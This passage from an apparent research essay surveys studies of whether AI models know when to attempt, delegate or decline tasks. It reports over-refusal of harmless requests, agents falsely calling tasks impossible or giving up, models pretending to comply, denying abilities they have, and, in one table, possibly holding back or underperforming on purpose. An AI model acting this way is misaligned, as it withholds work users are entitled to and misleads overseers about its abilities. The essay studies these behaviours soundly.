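How hard a task looked often predicted a model's choice at least as well as the model's uncertainty or success did. But the models frequently misread the visible signs of difficulty. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those.

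When the prompt allowed it, Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, and the explanations contradicted one another. The prompt did not include its score on the sample questions, but in one explanation it put that score at 22% and delegated, while in others it put it at 64% and answered.

Some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered all the sample questions correctly. OpenAI's models had a significant bias towards answering in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain its weak results, since a model that hardly ever delegates provides little evidence of how well it can tell questions apart.

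Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. The team did so by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones, both in their original formats. In most other cases, the team would have done substantially better if the stronger partner had answered everything.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report on 11 models, shows how a badly placed threshold can hide a useful ranking. Eight models were more accurate on the science questions they chose to answer than they had been on the whole set, but only two were on the short factual questions. Some models delegated too many of the factual questions, some delegated too few, and some changed right answers to wrong ones.

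The correlation between answering and being right differed much less between the sets. It was at most 0.32 before any controls, barely above the highest figure in the paper after controls, although the two studies covered different models. If models often misread the visible signs, that would help explain why controlling for them makes little difference.

### Can an outsider forecast a model's success equally well?

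A stricter test compares a model's forecasts of its own success with a different model's forecasts of the first model's success, because the second model can use far more information about a question than its length and topic.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an influential early study of such forecasts, introduced two scores that researchers still use. P(True) is the score behind the self-verification described earlier. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question, based on the question alone. Both scores can be informative even if the model has no special access to its own knowledge, because a second model might get the same information from the same question.

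Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to rank four questions by how hard they would find them, with the answers supplied. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, failing that, if it needed more tokens to answer. Large models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, where chance is 50%. Reasoning models did no better than others, although they answered more of the questions correctly. But the questions ranged from geography to abstract algebra, and an outsider could guess that algebra takes more tokens. Without an outsider's score for comparison, the 70% doesn't show that the models knew anything about themselves.

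Studies that do include an outsider have conflicting results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The advantage was often limited to simple tasks. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. When they asked models about grammar and word prediction, a model's replies matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

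Unlike those two studies, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) directly tested predictions of whether a model will succeed. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. When the predicting model could read the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When the predicting model saw only the question, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time.

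Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. The tie between them may mean only that neither model learned to pick out the questions Llama would fail.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models. This outside predictor judged finished answers to MMLU questions.

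| Model under assessment | Discrimination, model's own check | Discrimination, outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 |

The outside predictor did slightly better than Qwen3-32B's own check, even though it had never seen any results from that model. It beat Llama's check by a large margin, mostly because Llama's check was poor. Part of the predictor's skill is recognising wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. In a version trained on the question and only the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered discrimination from 0.852 to 0.847. This result doesn't mean that an outsider could replace a model's decision about which tasks to start, because there is no answer to assess before an attempt.

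### Forecasts from a model's activations

Davidov and colleagues used probes that estimated a model's chances of success as it worked, based on its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces. A probe can also make a forecast after the model has read a question but before it writes anything. The simplest probe is a linear formula. Researchers record the activations for thousands of questions and fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for questions the model then gets right and low for those it gets wrong. They then test the formula on new questions.

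Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it produced the first word of its answer. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from three families. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and they did better than the models' stated forecasts.

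But a model's activations also represent the question, so a probe could learn, as an outsider could, that the model usually gets questions about minor football clubs wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of a probe's success comes from such patterns. It concludes that, after accounting for them, models' awareness of their own knowledge contributes substantially less than earlier work had reported.

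In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's activations. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and later added one with 32 billion. On the full sets of factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations scored between 0.014 lower and 0.021 higher in discrimination than the best probe on another model's activations. Using a model's own activations gave a consistent advantage for only one of the four models on these questions, and for none of them on mathematics.

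The researchers suspected that the models were too similar for a difference to appear, since any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. So they looked separately at the questions that only one model in a pair got right. On two of the three factual sets, each model's own activations now had a small but significant advantage, of 0.015 to 0.034. On mathematics, there was still no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model has memorised.

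This is reasonable evidence that models have some private information about which facts they can recall. But the comparison favours the model's own activations, because that model is wrong on these questions whenever the other model is right, so any private signal that the other model will succeed is misleading. An owner also can't pick out these questions in advance without knowing the answers. The difference on the full sets, which is close to zero, is the better guide to what an owner would gain.

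### When a name is familiar but the fact is not

Part of the private signal seems to be recognition. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found patterns of activation in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening one pattern or the other could make a model decline questions about people it knew or invent facts about people who didn't exist. These patterns therefore help cause the model's choice to answer or decline.

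*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. Such a question activates a default response like "I can't answer this". A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates a second group of patterns that suppress the default, so the model answers. A made-up name doesn't activate the second group, so the default remains and the model gives an "I don't know" response.

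The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but can't retrieve the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal to answer, even though the model couldn't recall his papers.

A model's familiarity with a name depends roughly on how often the name appeared in the training data, while a correct answer depends on whether one particular fact did. The data may mention a novelist thousands of times without including where she went to school, or mention an obscure village only a few times but always with the fact needed to answer the question. Familiarity will still predict success on average, because the data tends to include more facts about names that appear more often.

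When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, familiarity with those words accounted for a substantial part of what the probes could predict on factual questions. Chi and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that a model's activations look the same when it recalls a wrong fact as when it recalls a right one. Recognition may therefore help a model avoid questions about people it has never heard of, but not questions on which it has learned something false.

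Models trained on similar text will also recognize similar names, so an outsider can estimate much of this signal from how well known the person is. That would help explain why other models' activations predict success almost as well as a model's own.

Even useful information in the activations may have little influence on the choice. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning before it chose whether to delegate to a tool. A neutral sentence, expressing neither confidence nor doubt, usually made little difference, but it changed the delegation rate by at least 3 percentage points in four of 18 experiments. In one, it lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 31.4 points, more than a sentence expressing confidence did. The model's ability to answer the questions had presumably changed far less.

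### What an outside predictor needs

For a delegator, it doesn't matter whether a forecast comes from self-knowledge or from reading the question carefully. An outside predictor can be just as useful, and on familiar kinds of task it may be better. With at most 5% wrong answers allowed on MMLU, Llama3-70B could answer 30 percentage points more of the questions using Xiao and colleagues' predictor than using its own confidence. On coding jobs, Shi and Assunção's score, based on other models' failures, also separated successes from failures much better than agents' own forecasts did.

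Both predictors needed records, and Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 marked answers from each model. On TriviaQA, which was not in its training data, their predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on that set, with a discrimination of 0.896. But its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Correcting them took roughly 700 marked answers, or 5% of the new set. An owner who relied on a fixed threshold would have needed that correction.

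Seven hundred marked answers are easy to collect for a quiz but very hard to collect for software projects that each take a day. Shi and Assunção's score is also impossible to compute for a job that no other model has tried. Less data may be enough. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found measures that need no marked examples and still strongly indicated how well a model would do on a new prediction task. However, these measures apply to whole tasks involving tables of data, not to single jobs.

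A system's own choice is available from the first task. On new work it may be useful even if it reflects only visible difficulty, because the owner may not have the time or expertise to judge how hard every job is. As records accumulate, the owner can check whether the choice still adds information by having the system attempt a sample of tasks regardless of its choice. The owner forecasts results with the outside predictor alone and then with the predictor and the system's choice together, and compares both sets of forecasts with the actual results on tasks not used to fit either method.

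## What does a refusal to attempt a task show?

What a refusal shows about a system's ability to do a task depends on why the system declined, and there are at least six possible causes.

| Cause | Example | Could the system do the task if it tried? |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the ability | A small model declines a hard proof | Rarely or never |
| Nobody could do it | A question asks for the largest prime number | No |
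| A tool or fact is missing | An agent has to make a payment but has no payment tool | Only once someone supplies it |
| A rule forbids it | A developer bars a model from some biology questions | Often |
| Training has made the system cautious | A model declines a harmless question that resembles a harmful one | Usually |
| The system has some other reason to hold back | Declining serves a goal of the system's better than trying | Possibly |

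A system could decline a task or underperform on it on purpose, so a refusal cannot prove inability.

The lack of a refusal doesn't prove ability either. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked at real chats in which people asked a model for something it had no means of doing. It found five recurring responses: refusing, answering with qualifications, steering the user to a different task, pretending to comply, and trying the task without mentioning any limits.

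### How much one refusal should change an estimate

Suppose a system with a base skill of 70% refuses 100 tasks. It refuses some because it would fail them, and the rest because of a rule unrelated to difficulty.

| Refusals from inability | Refusals from the rule | Tasks it could do, if it completes 70% of those the rule blocks | Tasks it could do, if it completes 90% of those the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
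| 90 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 63 | 81 |

If r is the share of refusals that come from inability, and s is the success rate on the tasks the rule blocks, the chance of success after a refusal is (1 − r)s. When r is 0.9, a refusal should lower the observer's estimate from 70% to 7%. When r is 0.1, a refusal should barely change the estimate. If the rule applies mainly to the system's best subjects, as in the last column, a refusal should raise the estimate to 81%.

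Bayes' rule gives r, the share of refusals caused by inability, from how often each cause produces a refusal. In the example, 30 of every 100 tasks are beyond the system. If it turns down half of them, inability accounts for 15 refusals per 100 tasks. If a rule blocks another 5, r is 15/20, or 75%. But if the system is overconfident and recognises only a tenth of the tasks beyond it, inability accounts for just 3 refusals, and r falls to 3/8, or about 38%. Refusals by an overconfident system are therefore weaker evidence of inability.

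Claude Fable 5 came close to the case in the last column. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. It released the model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities, with Fable 5 for general use. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. These refusals reflected Anthropic's restrictions, not a lack of knowledge.

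The refusals also made Fable 5's test scores hard to interpret. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that took over when Fable 5 declined, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set shows how well Fable 5 would have done on the questions it declined.

### Tasks with a missing tool

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, a method for testing whether agents notice that a task has become impossible. It starts with tasks that come with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task, and FeasiGen records which tools each successful run used. It then removes every tool that all the successful runs used. For example, if one successful run used a calendar and a payment tool, and the other used a search tool and the same payment tool,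 FeasiGen would remove only the payment tool.

This produced 1,036 tasks from four existing benchmarks. A tool that every run used isn't necessarily essential, since the models may just share a habit of using it. Two annotators therefore checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268, or 95%, were impossible. Eight of the other 15 were possible with one of the remaining tools, such as a search engine when the dictionary was gone.

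People who write tests by hand make the same mistake. dave.engineer (2025), in *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, quotes Anthropic on a benchmark that expected models to refuse to change a basic economy flight. Opus 4.5 legitimately changed the flight by upgrading the cabin first.

Cheng and colleagues instructed nine models to first judge whether the available tools were enough, and to reply "STOP" if they weren't. They also told the models not to use workarounds or answer from memory. The table shows five of the models' averages over the four benchmarks.

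| Model | Wrongly continued on impossible tasks | Completed the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The models did worst on τ-bench, a set of long customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99% of the impossible ones. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did best in its family, but the 27-billion-parameter version beat the 122-billion one. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model wrongly continued more often than the 70-billion one.

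A low rate of wrongly continuing means little unless we also know how often the system wrongly stops on feasible tasks. A system that stopped on every task would never wrongly continue, and one that stopped on a random 76.5% of tasks would match GPT-5.5's rate of wrongly continuing. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the models stopped on feasible tasks.

If the models could also stop on the original, feasible tasks, their success rates limit how often they did so, because a model can't complete a task it has refused. GPT-5.5 completed 51% of the original tasks, so it stopped on at most 49% of them, compared with 76.5% of the impossible ones. Its choice to stop therefore carried some information about whether a task was feasible. Qwen3.5-9B stopped on 26% of the impossible tasks and could have stopped on up to 42% of the original ones, so its results are compatible with no selection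 skill.

The same gap affects the results Cheng and colleagues report for pairs of models, in which a planner works out what the task requires and an executor carries it out. The eight pairs wrongly continued on 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% when it worked alone, but on 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the planner usually mattered more than changing the executor.

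The average is 49% for the nine single models and 12% for the eight pairs. The paper describes the overall improvement as a fall in the average from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and with GPT-5.5 as its planner.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs, which exposes a missing tool before any work starts. That is plausible, but they tested the planner-executor pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that had become more likely to stop on every task, feasible or not, would have produced the same numbers. Their combined score for each pair uses the success rate of the executor working alone, which assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task.

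The computer-use system in *CURA* has a first stage that checks whether a task can be done by reading files, inspecting windows and searching the web before the system changes anything. This stage refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones. A refusal at this stage is therefore strong evidence that the task is impossible, although the 74% detection rate has a margin of error of about 17 points because there were only 27 impossible tasks.

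### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets and covers six situations in which a model should abstain: the answer is unknown, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

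The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well just by abstaining. Of the 8,220 questions selected for *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), 45% were unanswerable. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall, meaning it abstained on every question where it should. But its precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, would be only 45%.

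The 20 models in the original study generally had high precision, so when they abstained, there was usually something wrong with the question. Their main fault was answering too often. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with details left out. Model size made almost no difference.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting a reasoning model think longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

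These were models from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models wrongly continued 14.6 points less often with reasoning on. The largest model wrongly continued 4.7 points more often, apparently because it offered helpful suggestions when it should have stopped.

Newer results suggest that the problem remains. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They also read the models' reasoning to see whether a model had noticed the omission. Even after training on such questions, one Qwen model noticed it 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time, so it answered at least 14% of the questions despite noticing that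 information was missing.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it. A definite answer is therefore poor evidence that a model detected no flaw in the question.

### False claims of inability

Systems also call tasks impossible when they aren't. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted such claims in *Skeptic*, a study of an agent that writes programs for a simulated robot. In one case, the robot's gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on air. The software reported only that the gripper had closed. When the drawer didn't open, the agent concluded that it was mechanically blocked. The system then abandoned a second task with the same drawer.

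The agent, which used the open model Qwen3.8-27B, worked through 60 tasks twice. On average, it declared 21 of them impossible, and 19.5 of those claims were false. Sun and colleagues then gave it a log of measurements after each failure, such as how far the gripper had closed and whether anything was between its jaws. They also set a stricter test for the lessons it could save for later tasks. The average number of impossibility claims fell by half, to 10.5, but 8.5 of those, or about four in five, were still false.

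A claim that a step was impossible counted as false if any version of the system reported in the study reached 80% success on the task. That success shows that the task was possible, but not that the agent could do it when it made the claim. Reruns provide better evidence of that. In one version of the system, the agent declared a step impossible in eight tasks and then reached 80% success when it tried them again.

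Seven other results are harder to classify. The agent had failed every trial of these tasks, but it succeeded in 342 of 350 trials once it had strategies written by Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers rewrote or removed the claims of impossibility in its notes and made it try three different strategies, it succeeded in only 9 of 350. The agent could carry out a good strategy but could rarely find one on its own. Whether that counts as inability depends on how much help its owner can give.

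Language models have also denied abilities they have in ordinary conversation. Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things in ASCII art, telling it to leave morality aside and that it didn't have to draw anything. The model can make such drawings, but it said it could draw some subjects and couldn't draw others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't have this problem. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers the term "learned incapacity" for a model that still has an ability but has been trained in a way that leads it to say "I cannot". The term is a metaphor and doesn't indicate how common the behaviour is.

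Agents sometimes give up without good reason on tasks they have the means to continue. In one case from *Drift-Bench* (2026), an agent got an empty search result, moved on to the next step and completed the task. When it could also ask the user for clarification, it gave up as soon as it got the same empty result, without asking anything. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent stopped about a minute into a research project, having written only a hypothesis, and said it was ready for the next instruction. These two cases don't show how often this happens.

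### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Its measured rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* gives Anthropic's 2025 refusal rates for harmless requests: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

Refusal rates are much higher on prompts that people have written or selected because they look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them harmless. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in the older XSTest collection. On the newer FalseReject collection, Gemini 3 Flash refused 15.2%, Claude Opus 5 refused 15.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2%.

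Many refusals don't come from the model. Across all prompts, harmful and harmless, Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 794 prompts, 517 of them harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, and each of the other four models had 38 or fewer. An observer who counted blocks as the model's own choices would misattribute about half of Opus 5's apparent refusals.

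Developers may accept such errors deliberately. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity, and that its filters will continue to block some benign requests. Stricter rules within a model can lead to the same errors. On one set of cybersecurity tests for its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A stricter threshold would produce this result even if the model had become no better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

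### Checks that separate the causes

The first question is whether the model or a filter declined. Jordan could tell from the codes that providers return with each reply. The model's explanation is less reliable. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user describes a model that refuses to summarise ordinary news stories and gives a reason each time. A reply warns against treating that reason as an accurate error message.

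A forced attempt is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If the system completes the task, and a lucky guess is unlikely, it was able to do it. If it fails, it may be unable, or it may not have made a full effort. Sometimes a firmer request is enough to get an attempt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked older open models to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt left them free to respond as they liked, Llama2-13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma2-9B refused 40%. The models tended to refuse less when the prompt insisted on an answer. If a rule rightly forbids the task, the owner can instead test the system on a harmless task that needs the same skill.

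Rewording a refused task helps to identify whether the model refused out of caution. The new version should be just as difficult as the old one and differ only in its topic or phrasing. Claude 3 Sonnet's claims about ASCII art changed with the subject of the drawing, so a general inability to draw can't explain them. But if the new wording also makes the task easier, that could be why the model goes from refusing to succeeding.

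If a missing tool might be the cause, the owner can restore it and run the same task again. A system that stops only when the tool is missing is responding to its absence. A system that stops both times has some other reason, and one that continues both times either hasn't detected that the tool is missing or hasn't acted on it. Running all of FeasiGen's tasks with and without the tool, using the same instructions each time, would also provide the missing figure for how often systems stop when they shouldn't.

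Repeating a prompt can show whether a refusal was partly a matter of chance. Jordan repeated each refused prompt four times, leaving out the harmful ones. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the scorable prompts drew both refusals and answers. Under a looser scoring rule, the share rose to between 22% and 35%, so these figures are rough. Most refusals were stable, but that doesn't reveal their cause, because a model would refuse every time whether it was following a firm rule or completely lacked the ability.

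A system that fails several forced attempts in a row may still be able to do the task some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of success on each run, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

An owner can learn how much weight to give a refusal, without finding the cause of each one, by making the system attempt a random sample of the tasks it refused. A sample of 50 gives the success rate on refused tasks to within about 14 percentage points. The sample should come from one kind of work, since the mix of causes may be quite different in another. The causes still matter for deciding what to do next. The owner can supply a missing tool or rewrite an overcautious instruction, but has to give a task beyond the system's ability to someone else.

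## Does training improve the choice, or only make systems decline more?

After a system is trained to decline more tasks, its record on the tasks it still attempts will often look better. Training may have improved how the system ranks tasks by its chance of success, which raises discrimination, or it may only have moved the threshold for attempting a task. An owner who can see the system's confidence scores can move that threshold without any training, so only a rise in discrimination means the system has become better at choosing tasks.

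### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and declining scores none, so the best strategy is never to decline.

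Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and gives 36 wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that a test's instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with the penalty announced in advance, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, apparently by mistake.) With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 64 − 108 = −44, and the model that declines still scores 60.

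The penalty removes the reward for guessing, but a model that guesses too much can still raise its score by skipping questions at random, as it can on the AA-Omniscience index.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
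| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Selective accuracy | 24% | 46% |

The newer model's choices probably carry a lot of information. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted. If it would also get about 24% right when made to answer everything, it would be right on only about 4% of those it declined. But the comparison can't show that training made the model better at ranking questions by how likely it was to get them right. The older model answered almost every question, so we can't tell from its choices whether it could have ranked them equally well.

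Kalai and colleagues attribute models' errors only partly to incentives. They also prove that a model trained on error-free text can still make errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after training on that text alone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but run no experiment to separate them.

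Another objection is that test scores may not be the main incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate replies during training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing the tests would not change that preference. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, although they influence what developers build.

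*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. If that view is right, developers can only manage and disclose false answers. A model can always decline when it is uncertain, as OpenAI replies, but this only helps if the model is uncertain about the questions it would get wrong, and a penalty for wrong answers doesn't supply that information.

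### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In one version, R-Tuning, the developer first has the model answer a set of training questions and checks its answers. The developer then trains the model on examples that give the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, "I am unsure" counts as declining. Other versions put "I don't know" in place of the answer. In both cases, the labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

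Reinforcement learning instead has the model write several replies to each question, scores them, and makes the ones that score above average more likely. A method called TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r for declining, usually 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2. In theory, a developer can therefore set this threshold by choosing r. Setting r to −0.5 puts the threshold at 0.25, and setting it to 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.75.

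In practice, changing r, the reward for declining, has little effect on how often a model declines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained separate models with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions. The share answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth it varied by 7 points, but the model answered more questions when the reward for declining was higher.

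When they tried a wider range of rewards on another model, coverage stayed near 100% at r = −1, where declining scores the same as a mistake. It dropped abruptly at −0.9 and then changed little. Che and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, trace the problem to a fading training signal. If all replies to a question earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

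### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer can also leave declining out of training and reward the model for stating accurate confidence, so that the owner can set the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

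c − (q − c)².

At full confidence, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

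Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The ACUTE Protocol* that a system can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average success rate. Damani and colleagues' reward also favors models that are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly earns an average reward of 0.20 if it always states 100% confidence, 0.36 if it always states 60%, and 0.60 if it states 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

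They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training and confidence signal | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Discrimination, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
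|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, separately trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The discrimination of the model's stated confidence rose from chance to 0.69, so this result passes the test. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). However, the ordinary model's token probabilities already ranked its answers slightly better, at 0.72. An owner with access to those probabilities could therefore have ranked HotpotQA answers at least as well without the special reward, although the probabilities themselves would have needed recalibration.

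The evidence that training improves the choice is stronger outside the training domain. On six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, the stated confidence still had a discrimination of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative. The threshold carried over less well, with a calibration error of 0.21, which is too large for an owner to rely on the stated probabilities as given.

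Training on mathematics gave weaker results. Discrimination was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, while a separate classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics. Showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training raised its scores to 0.78 and 0.66, but cut its accuracy on the other subjects from 51% to 44%.

### When training changes the skill being judged

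The models in Damani and colleagues' study judged finished answers, whereas Yang and colleagues trained models to choose before writing any answer. Because the same network both solves the questions and predicts whether it can, training it to predict may change which questions it can solve.

To make the training labels, the researchers had each model try every question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did. They then trained the model to predict these labels, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a matching choice and −1 for any other. After training, they had the model try each test question five times and compared its choices with what it could now solve.

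They score the choices by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and those it can't. A model that attempts everything scores below 0.5, and one that always chooses correctly scores 1. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Macro-F1, maths | Solving ability kept, maths | Macro-F1, science | Solving ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
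| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Imitation, labels only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Imitation, labels with a stronger model's reasons | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

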